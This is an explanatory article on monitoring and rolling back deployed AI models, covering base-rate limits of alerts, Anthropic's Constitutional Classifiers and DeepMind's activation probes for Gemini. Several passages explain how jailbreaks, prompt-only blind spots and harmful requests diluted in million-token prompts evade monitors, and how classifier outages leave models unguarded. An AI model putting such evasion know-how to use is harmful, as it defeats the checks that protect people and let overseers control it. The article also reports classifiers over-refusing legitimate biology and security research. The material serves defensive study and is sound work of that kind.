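# Real-time monitoring and rollback of deployed AI models

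## What can be watched and what can be reversed

Real-time monitoring of a deployed AI model means examining its inputs, outputs and actions while it is serving users. Rollback means returning the model, its settings or the data it has changed to an earlier state after something has gone wrong. Both depend on a company running the model on servers it controls, which users reach over a network, as they do with ChatGPT or Claude. Once people can download a model's files and run them on their own machines, its developer can't monitor or recall those copies. For this reason, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) leaves freely downloadable models out of its plan for handling models that prove dangerous after release.

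Companies also test models before release, but O'Brien and colleagues doubt that testing can suffice. A general-purpose model has more uses than any test can cover, and some failures appear only when it interacts with other software and real adversaries. Users also keep finding ways to make a released model more capable, for instance by connecting it to tools. This problem has become more pressing since 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's first at that level. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without anyone guiding each step. OpenAI still judged the model fit for release, partly because it has monitors that can halt a task midway.

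### The path of a request

Suppose a travel company has built a booking assistant on a hosted model, and a traveller asks it to move a flight to Friday. The request reaches the provider with the travel company's key attached, and the provider checks the account. At this point, a monitor has access to the company's identity, history and traffic volume, but not the content of the request. Because the key does not identify the traveller, OpenAI recommends but does not require that its customers attach a "safety identifier", a stable scrambled code for each end user, so that it can trace misuse to one person.

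The next step is routing, in which software picks the model version and the machine that will answer. The model name in the request does not always determine the version. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the model behind a name can change and depends on the access that OpenAI has approved for the project. Operators therefore need a record of which version answered each request to identify later which answers a faulty version produced.

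The travel company's standing instructions, called the system prompt, then go before the traveller's words. A classifier, which is a model that scores text for one property, such as whether it involves help with a weapon, can read the whole input before the main model writes anything. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a service that runs both the prompt and the answer through a set of classifiers. An input check cannot show how the model will respond.

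The inference server converts the text into tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. Two more kinds of evidence are available here: telemetry (token counts, delays, power draw and network traffic) and the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that a probe adds little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Only whoever runs the server can read the activations, which rules out the travel company but not a firm that hosts an open model itself. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes probes for 29 open models. These probes run inside vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving language models.

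A model generates its answer token by token, and most services pass the text on as it forms. A streaming classifier scores the unfinished text and can cut it off. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a reply that its classifiers interrupt ends with a refusal code, but the network request still registers as a success. A customer who monitors only error rates will therefore miss these refusals.

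To change the flight, the model writes a tool call, a structured instruction that the travel company's software carries out in the booking system. The provider's monitor can read the call and the result returned to the model as new input, but it cannot observe what actually happened in the booking system. For agents (models that act through tools over many steps) that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI therefore makes the customer responsible for part of the checking. The customer should compare each proposed call with the approved scope before executing it, and refuse by default when no reviewer is available.

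The last place a monitor can look is the logs, where it can examine an agent's whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of its reasoning, tool calls and results. It can also compare the traveller's request with last week's requests or with those of a thousand other accounts. Some customers have contracts under which the provider retains no data. For these customers, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, presumably because it will have less data to review afterwards.

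### Checking before and checking after

A blocking monitor checks an output or action before it goes through. It can prevent harm, but it adds delay for everyone and can use only the information available so far. An after-the-fact monitor reviews the complete record once the output or action has gone through. It can use a slow and expensive model, but the harm may already be done.

How long monitoring makes people wait depends a good deal on when the checks run. *SentGuard* (2026) compares ways of checking an answer in 16 pieces. Pausing the main model for every check added 576 milliseconds. When the model produced between 20 and 160 tokens a second, checking each piece while it wrote the next added 36 milliseconds, no more than a single check at the end. At 320 tokens a second, the checker began to fall behind, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

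Some systems fall between the two types. Microsoft has offered an asynchronous filter that sends text to the user immediately while checking it. In its documentation, Microsoft commits to sending a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, so a user may read a few paragraphs before the filter flags them. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may hold back the stream for a user it considers suspicious, run further checks on the response, and then release either the whole answer or none of it.

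The same choice applies to agents' actions. The trade outlet SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents checks actions after they happen, and that a faster version could eventually check them beforehand. For Astra, OpenAI already deploys classifiers that examine the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that looks unauthorised. ChatGPT users may then be able to review the action and continue, but when software calls the model directly, the task ends. OpenAI concedes that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no evident connection to cybersecurity.

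O'Brien and colleagues point out that security teams sometimes delay acting against an intruder so they can learn who it is and how to keep it from coming back.

### Why most alerts are false

A monitor's false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, calls these the miss rate and the false alarm rate. It notes that misses let misbehaviour through, while false alarms trigger needless interventions and overwhelm reviewers.

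The probability that an alert is real depends on how common harm is, as well as on the monitor's detection and false-positive rates. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor flags 90% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the alerts would be real. At five minutes an alert, reviewers would need about 840 hours to check them all.

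In general, if a share *p* of requests is harmful, the monitor catches a share *d* of those, and it flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, then

share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the share of alerts that are real depends much more on *f* than on *d*. Raising *d* from 90% to 100% in the example would add only ten real alerts, compared with ten thousand false ones. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is also the limiting factor for systems that look for break-ins on computer networks.

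Published results can look much better than this because the test sets contain so much more harm. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model judging the conduct of agents caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of innocent ones. Because 8.1% of the runs in the test were rogue, about 60% of its alerts were correct. On the invented traffic above, where one request in 100,000 is harmful, only about one in 5,900 of the same judge's alerts would be correct. Even when harm is common, the standard is hard to meet. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict misconduct before it happens, and assumes that 8% of cases are bad. No model in the test met both of the thresholds it calls lenient: at most 25% of bad cases missed and at least 70% of alerts correct.

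The usual remedy is a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute examines everything and passes doubtful cases to one that uses more. Suppose the second monitor in the example receives the 10,090 alerts and keeps 90% of the 90 real ones, which leaves 81. The share of remaining alerts that are real then depends on how many of the 10,000 false alerts it also keeps.

| Share of false alerts that the second stage keeps | False alerts left | Real alerts left | Share of alerts that are real |
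|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 81 | 4% |
| 5% | 500 | 81 | 14% |
| 1% | 100 | 81 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 81 | 89% |

For half the alerts to be real, the second stage can keep no more than 81 of the 10,000 false alarms, or about 0.8%. Reviewers then need under 14 hours instead of 840. The second stage also misses nine more real cases, so the cascade catches 81 of the original 100.

That 0.8% is harder to achieve than it looks, because the second stage has to reach it on requests the first has already misjudged, such as a toxicologist's questions about nerve agents. A figure from ordinary traffic doesn't show how well the second stage performs on those requests. If both stages misjudge the same requests, the second adds little. There is some evidence that different kinds of monitor make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that the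 scores of an activation probe and a text classifier agreed less with each other than the scores of two text classifiers did. But this was measured on attempts to break the system's defences, so it bears more directly on missed attacks than on false alarms in everyday traffic.

A cascade also allows the operator to set the first stage to flag more requests, since a flag there only triggers a second check. But the second stage must then reject a larger share of false alerts. If the first stage in the example caught 99 harmful requests while also flagging 5% of the harmless ones, the second would receive half a million false alerts. For half the final alerts to be real, it could let through only about one in 5,600 of those false alerts.

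Whether a monitor is accurate enough to use depends on what its alerts trigger. In a month-long trial on live traffic, Cunningham and colleagues' probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. If 100 of 10 million requests were harmful, that rate would produce 5,000 refusals, at most 2% of them correct. A company can tolerate this when each alert withholds only one answer, but it could not sensibly close 5,000 accounts on such evidence. Analysts who open fifty alerts to find one real case are also liable to what O'Brien and colleagues call alert fatigue.

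False alarms are a bigger problem with agents, because a long task gives a monitor many chances to raise one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false positive rate at each step gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten steps and 64% over twenty, if the errors are independent. Gao also shows that a probe can do well on a summary statistic and still be useless as an alarm. In a test of agents exposed to malicious instructions, one probe ranked an unsafe attempt above a safe one about 92 times in 100, but when its threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The test was small, as Gao acknowledges, but it is a good reason to ask for a monitor's detection rate at a stated false positive rate.

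### Four things called rollback

An alert is little use unless someone can act on it. "Rollback" refers to four different actions, and a company that is well prepared for one may be unable to carry out another.

The most literal form of rollback is to restore a model's earlier weights, the numbers it learned in training. The company must have kept those weights, have enough free machines to run them at full load, and have some reason to think that the older model lacks the fault. O'Brien and colleagues foresee cases in which it is unclear whether going back one version would help, so the developer has to withdraw several. Because customers may depend on what the newer model could do, they want developers to agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance (an older model, ordinary software, or even human operators) and to include the right to switch in the contract.

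A hosted model can also go wrong when its weights haven't changed. A new system prompt, a changed routing rule or an update to the inference software can make its answers worse, and the fix is to restore the earlier settings or serving code. This takes minutes if engineers have kept every version and recorded when each went live. Otherwise they have to guess which change to reverse. Guessing gets harder as the detection lag (the time between the start of a fault and the operator's recognition of it) grows, because more changes are made in the meantime. Many operators begin with a canary release, which applies a change to a small share of traffic while the old version still serves everyone else.

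A developer can restrict access to a model without changing the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues describe options ranging from blocking single users, to capping the number of prompts or removing features such as tool use, to complete shutdown. How precisely a developer can target users depends on whether customers have attached identifiers in advance. Under its cybersecurity rules, OpenAI may suspend one end user, after human review and warnings, if the customer sends an identifier for each user; otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. The company also needs to set thresholds in advance. When an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning, then cuts off access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. OpenAI currently cannot unblock an individual identifier that it has blocked for a high-confidence violation.

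Someone must also have the authority to withdraw a model from all users. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the line stop production, as one way of sharing that power. They observe that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers relied on either. A company whose model is used in hospitals and power grids will hesitate longer to withdraw it.

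The fourth act is undoing what an agent has done in the world, and restoring an earlier version of the model hardly helps with this. If the booking assistant cancelled the traveller's old seat and the airline has since sold it, a rollback will not recover the seat. Repair depends on backups that the agent could not alter and a chronological log of its actions. OpenAI recommends that customers running cybersecurity agents keep audit logs, set independent limits on the files and networks the agents can reach, and require human approval for high-risk changes. These precautions also help with repair. Some effects cannot be reversed. O'Brien and colleagues give the examples of a user receiving instructions for designing a pathogen and a thief copying a model's weights. They propose an automatic filter to stop such instructions before they leave the server, because a person would step in too late.

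## Screening text as it is written: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Claude models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get past this training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop the most worrying kind, the universal jailbreak, which works on nearly every question in a subject. An untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon must complete many steps, needs detailed instructions for each, and cannot tell when an answer is wrong. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is not much help to them, but a universal one in effect gives them the model without its safeguards.

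Their defence adds two classifiers to Claude, one for the prompt and one for the reply.

### From a list of rules to a classifier

The classifiers start from a written list of rules, called a "constitution", that sorts content into allowed and forbidden. The list for chemical weapons allows explaining high-school chemistry but forbids purifying restricted chemicals. The rules include allowed content so that the classifiers don't block everything that mentions chemistry.

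The team then had a language model, trained to be helpful but not to refuse, write training prompts and replies in every category on the list. Software translated and rephrased these examples and combined them with known jailbreaks to teach the classifiers to recognise disguised versions of the same content. Another model generated new attacks. To reduce false alarms, the team added harmless text collected from contractors rather than from customers' chats. When a new danger comes up, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples from it.

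The input classifier reads the whole prompt before Claude answers. The output classifier scores the reply as it streams, estimating at each token the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the reply stops.

Training such a classifier is awkward because the label describes the whole reply, and a harmful reply may open with several harmless sentences. One method compares the estimate at every token with the final label. Training is then stable, but Cunningham and colleagues later pointed out a flaw: if a harmful and a harmless reply share the same opening, this method pushes the estimate towards 50% throughout that opening. The other method uses the highest estimate so far, which fits the way the classifier works in service, since nobody can take back a decision to stop. But then only one token in each reply teaches the classifier anything,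 and training can become unstable. Sharma and colleagues moved gradually from the first method to the second:

training estimate = (1 − ω) × (estimate at this token) + ω × (highest estimate so far),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

### What the testers achieved

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws, and about 183 took an active part. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got them answered. A language model graded each answer against the one Claude would give without safeguards, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as well. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours attacking the prototype (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

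None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine had answers to more than six. When full detail was required, no report had answers to more than five, and the best tester got answers to six across all their reports. The input classifier seems to have provided most of the protection. On a sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against Claude with only its ordinary training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

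Sharma and colleagues also estimate how often an attacker would get detailed answers to every step of a long process. They assume a 60% chance at each step, based on their best tester's results. If the process has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker would get all ten answers about 0.6% of the time. Assuming independence favors the defense, because an attacker who fails at one step can try again or look the answer up elsewhere. The paper offers the calculation only as an illustration.

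The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was never a candidate for release. The team built a second system from a smaller model, with a longer list of allowed content and a forbidden list limited to chemical weapons. The figures people usually quote are for this second system. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations) and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It let through fewer than 5% of a set of machine-generated attacks, compared with 86% for Claude with only its ordinary training.

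The 405 testers never attacked this second system, which had been tested only with automated attacks. The system they did attack was too strict to use, so the evidence from human attackers and the evidence that the method is practical come from different systems. Wider coverage also increased false positives. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to a different list, written for the testers' wider range of weapons, the false positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a later summary of the work, reports that a bounty programme for the first generation produced one universal jailbreak.

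### Reading the reply beside the prompt

The first system's output classifier checked replies without the prompt. A reply such as "use the second one, for twenty minutes" could be cooking advice or dangerous instructions, depending on the question. Further testing at Anthropic found attacks that exploited this gap. These attacks also made Claude less useful to the attacker. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74% to 32% and 49%. But Cunningham and colleagues think the difference between the two results suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy even less.

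The successor system, published in January 2026, therefore begins with an "exchange classifier". It processes the prompt first, then uses it as context to score the reply in batches of tokens. The server saves its computation on earlier text, so the classifier does not have to reprocess the conversation for every batch.

Cunningham and colleagues count high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that get more than five of eight test questions answered with half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 on the new one, so the rate per attempt fell by a little over half. This difference could be due to chance. At the old rate, 226,000 equally skilled attempts would have produced about four, with roughly a one in five chance of two or fewer. The argument for joint scoring depends more on the kind of attack it blocks than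 on this count.

The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run than the old pair, because a larger model now had to read the replies.

### Two stages and a probe

To reduce compute, the team added a smaller classifier that read all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one, which was about three times its size and made the final decision. Together with newer models and faster software, this cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4. Updating the larger classifier alone gave a threefold saving, so only part of the reduction came from using two classifiers.

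The first stage used most of the remaining compute. If running the large classifier on all the traffic takes 1 unit of compute, running one a third the size takes 0.33, and passing 10% of the traffic to the large one adds 0.1. The small classifier then accounts for about 77% of the total, so the next saving had to come from there.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with an activation probe, which uses numbers that Claude has already computed. In their example using Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe examines every exchange, and when its score is high enough, an external classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also reads the exchange. The final score gives the probe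 a weight of 0.55 and the external classifier 0.45.

The second stage keeps the probe's score because the probe and the external classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the combination let through fewer than either did alone. A cascade of the two also beat the external classifier alone while using about a hundredth of the compute. The team chose the best weighting for each combination on the same data it used to measure success, which slightly inflates the result, although equal weights did nearly as well.

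Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs as follows.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

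The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Its 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on live traffic, during which the classifiers scored requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on them. In its summary, Anthropic calls this an 87% drop in refusals from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But the drop is only about a third when compared with the team's rebuilt version of the older design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073% on live traffic. The final system refuses somewhat more than the two designs before it, so its advantages are lower compute use and, probably, robustness.

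Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. At the first design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average. Even at that rate, testers would find one or none a little over one time in ten, so the result is encouraging but hardly conclusive. Participants in the bounty programme for the two-stage version found no attack that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to every question. Experts outside the programme, however, found universal jailbreaks for that version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

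### How often to score, and how much to hold back

The 2025 output classifier gives a score at every token, and the exchange classifier gives one per batch. The size of the batch limits how much forbidden text can reach the user. Suppose that a service scores every 50 tokens and the model writes 80 tokens a second. Harmful text that begins just after one check then runs for about 0.6 seconds, or perhaps 40 words, before the next. If the classifier takes another 0.2 seconds to return its verdict and the model keeps writing, 16 more tokens go out. The most that can escape is

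*k* + *vc* tokens,

where *k* is the number of tokens between checks, *v* the model's speed in tokens per second, and *c* the classifier's delay in seconds. Here that comes to 66 tokens. This assumes that the classifier recognises the harm at the first check that includes it, and it may need to see more.

An operator can stop the leak by holding back each batch until its check is complete. In this example, every user would wait about 0.8 seconds longer for the first words, including the great majority whose requests are harmless. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much harm a short fragment can do. Forty words are a small part of a weapons protocol that runs to several pages, but more than enough to reveal a password. An attacker could also collect fragments from many interrupted replies, and a classifier that checks one exchange at a time will not detect this.

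Checking more often shortens both the leak and the wait. If the server saves the classifier's earlier work, the classifier doesn't have to reread the text at each check. A 1,000-token reply scored every 50 tokens needs 20 checks, but the classifier reads only 1,000 tokens of reply in total, instead of the 10,500 it would read if it started again each time. But frequent checks also give a classifier more chances to stop a harmless reply because of one odd word. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, which makes the probe react a little later.

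Classifiers only help if the serving software stops a reply once it is flagged. One report in the 2025 programme seemed to show a complete bypass of the prototype, but Anthropic found that the classifier had flagged the reply and a software error had let up to 128 tokens through afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues also ran into infrastructure bugs that acted as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end. An operator can do this by sending text that the classifier is known to flag through the live service and checking what comes out.

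### When the monitor is down

An external classifier runs as a separate program, so it can crash or fall behind while Claude keeps generating text. The operator must decide in advance whether the service should then answer without screening or refuse to answer. Cunningham and colleagues give no rule for making this choice, but their figures help in estimating the consequences of each option.

A classifier that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Refusing every request during the outage would turn away 0.1% of the month's traffic if requests arrive evenly, which is twice the share the classifier itself refuses. Answering every request would leave the model unguarded, and an attacker who could overload the classifier might choose when this happens. Refusing is the better choice for requests about weapons, since nobody can recall instructions once they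 are out. For less dangerous content, an operator could reasonably answer and review the records later.

The two-stage design means far fewer refusals if only the external classifier fails. The service can keep answering requests that the probe classifies as harmless and refuse only the 5.5% or so that the probe would have passed on. Over the same 43 minutes, those refusals would make up less than 0.006% of the month's traffic. The operator could also send those requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them.

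A classifier that wrongly labels everything "harmless" is harder to notice than one that crashes, because requests go through as usual. Monitoring the share of traffic that the probe escalates can help operators notice this. At 10,000 requests a minute, the probe should escalate about 550, so a minute with no escalations almost certainly means a fault. Final refusals would reveal the fault more slowly, because at a rate of 0.05% there would be only about five a minute.

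### Few subjects, and the researchers who work in them

Critics object that these classifiers guard only a handful of subjects and hinder the people who study them. The second problem is hard to see in the average refusal rate. If one request in 200 concerned laboratory biology or chemistry, and the 0.05% of requests that were refused all came from that group, one in ten requests in the group would be refused. Neither paper reports a burden that high, but both have findings that point in that direction. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

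This problem has grown with newer models. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Fable was for everyone and had additional safeguards, while Mythos was for selected organisations. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the subjects that Fable's classifiers flagged: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output. When a request triggered the biology or cybersecurity filter, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no such fallback, which leaves up to one in twenty that did. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the paper's 0.05%, but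 Fable's users clearly triggered the classifiers far more often than that number would suggest.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions were sent to the older model. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, also found the biology and cybersecurity filters very sensitive, but accepted them as consistent with Anthropic's stated views. It objected more to the restrictions on developing frontier language models, which it called the damaging part of the release. Anthropic amended its description of those restrictions two days after publishing Fable 5's system card, which reports the model's abilities and safeguards.

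Anthropic concedes much of the complaint. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, states that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, and that the classifiers would go on blocking some harmless work. Anthropic argues that a false alarm is now less disruptive than it was in 2025. The user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. This is a fair answer for a company or university laboratory with time to apply, but it is less helpful to a student, or to a researcher who needs the stronger model the same day.

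Anthropic also adjusts the filters to the model. The June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which is much weaker at cyberattacks than Mythos 5, describes safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Claude Opus 5, released in July, has the same safeguards as Fable 5 with one exception. According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 5 users may search source code for vulnerabilities, which defenders do all the time, but may not search compiled programs. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model's classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable's. Fable 5.1 gained the same permission, but its safeguards still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5, so the wider margin evidently accounts for some of the difference.

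The current version, Fable 5.2, arrived in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks doesn't establish that by itself, since a classifier that missed more attacks would also block less. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs biomedical researchers to its recently expanded verification programme.

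Keeping the list of subjects short also limits false alarms, because every subject that a blocking classifier covers brings its own. Anthropic reserves the strictest treatment for harms that it considers catastrophic and relies partly on later review for the rest. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, the server adds a short instruction asking Claude whether the conversation breaches the company's usage policy. This takes little extra computation because the server has kept its earlier work on the conversation, and Claude has to write only a few more tokens.

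On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes that the system only marks conversations for investigation and blocks nothing, so a 1% false positive rate is tolerable. The detection rates measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both miss. Self-assessment also relies on the judgement of the same model that the user may have just manipulated, and Anthropic acknowledges that the method can miss harm when someone deliberately tries to evade the safeguards.

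## Reading a model's internal activations: Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In a cascade like Anthropic's, the probe examines everything, and an attack that it scores as harmless never reaches the more careful classifier. In a January 2026 paper, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied how such probes fail. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. They found that a probe trained on short prompts can miss nearly every attack hidden in a long prompt, and that changing how the probe combines evidence from different tokens fixes most of the problem.

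Cyberattacks are a hard test for the probes because harmful requests look very similar to useful ones. A programmer checking her own code for vulnerabilities may type almost the same words as an attacker looking for them in someone else's.

### From activations to a score

Each layer of a model produces an activation, a list of numbers, for every token. Kramár and colleagues use the activations from a layer halfway through Gemini. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the list by its own learned weight and adds up the results. If a token's activation were (2, −1, 3) and the weights were (1, 2, 0.5), the token would score 2 − 2 + 1.5 = 1.5. Training adjusts the weights until attacks score high and harmless prompts score low.

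A prompt has many tokens, so the probe has to pool their scores into one. Mean pooling takes the average:

score = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w*·*x*ⱼ,

where *n* is the number of tokens, *x*ⱼ is the activation of token *j*, *w* is the list of weights, and the dot stands for multiplying and adding as above. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system treats the prompt as an attack.

Averaging dilutes a short attack in a long prompt. If 100 tokens of a million-token prompt score +5 and the other 999,900 score −1, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the attack. Those 100 tokens would raise the average above zero only if the prompt had fewer than 600 tokens. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several software projects, so an attacker can easily paste in that much harmless code.

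Attention pooling lets some tokens count for more than others. A small neural network first converts each activation *x*ⱼ into a new list *y*ⱼ. One set of learned weights, *q*, then determines how much the token counts, and another, *v*, gives its score:

score = Σⱼ exp(*q*·*y*ⱼ)(*v*·*y*ⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*y*ⱼ).

A probe usually has several such pairs of *q* and *v*, called heads, and adds up their results. This is of limited help. If each harmful token in the example counted 50 times as much as a harmless one, the average would still be −0.97. Raising it to zero would take a factor of about 2,000. In a 1,000-token prompt with the same 100 harmful tokens, a factor of two would be enough, so training on short prompts does little to push a probe toward such extreme weights.

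MultiMax, one of the paper's new designs, drops the average and takes the highest score that any token reaches. With *H* heads,

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ·*y*ⱼ), for *h* from 1 to *H*.

With one head, the prompt in the example scores 5 no matter how much harmless code surrounds the attack. But each extra harmless token could also score high by chance. If one harmless token in a million crossed the threshold, independently of the rest, a harmless 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a harmless 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time.

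The design that the team selected for further tests, the maximum of rolling means, is a compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. For one head,

score = maxₜ [Σⱼ *α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σⱼ *α*ⱼ], with *j* running from *t* − 9 to *t*,

where *v*ⱼ is the token's score and *α*ⱼ is its attention weight. If the weights are equal, a single token at +5 among nine at −1 gives only −0.4, while ten harmful tokens in a row still give 5.

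These probes can keep up with text as it arrives. An attention probe needs to store only two numbers per head, the average so far, *A*, and the total weight so far, *Z*. When a token with score *v* and weight *e*ˢ arrives, the server adds *e*ˢ to *Z* and then updates the average:

new *A* = *A* + (*e*ˢ/*Z*)(*v* − *A*).

The rolling design needs the highest average so far and the scores and weights of the last ten tokens. The server doesn't have to go back over the earlier text in either case.

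### When the prompts change

The training set contained 3,175 examples. Nearly all were short, and only 41 were multi-turn attacks. The tests deliberately used different kinds of input. To make long prompts, the team surrounded short requests with public code on a related subject. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Other tests used known jailbreaks, attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns. The tests also included harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

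To set each probe's threshold, the team minimised a weighted average of its error rates on separate validation data:

weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights.

False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. The weight on ordinary traffic is large because real attacks are rare, and even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms for each real attack. With these weights, flagging one more percentage point of ordinary requests is worthwhile only if it cuts missed attacks by more than ten points. Because the weight on security questions is low, security researchers will get more of the false alarms.

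These weights substantially affect the selected probe's error rates. In an earlier version, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1, the selected probe flagged 0.21% of ordinary short requests instead of 0.7%, but it missed 16.71% of short attacks instead of 8.58%.

The main results, with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself as a classifier for comparison, were as follows.

| Monitor | Ordinary short requests flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
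|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 35.50% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% | 20.85% | 38.52% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
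| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

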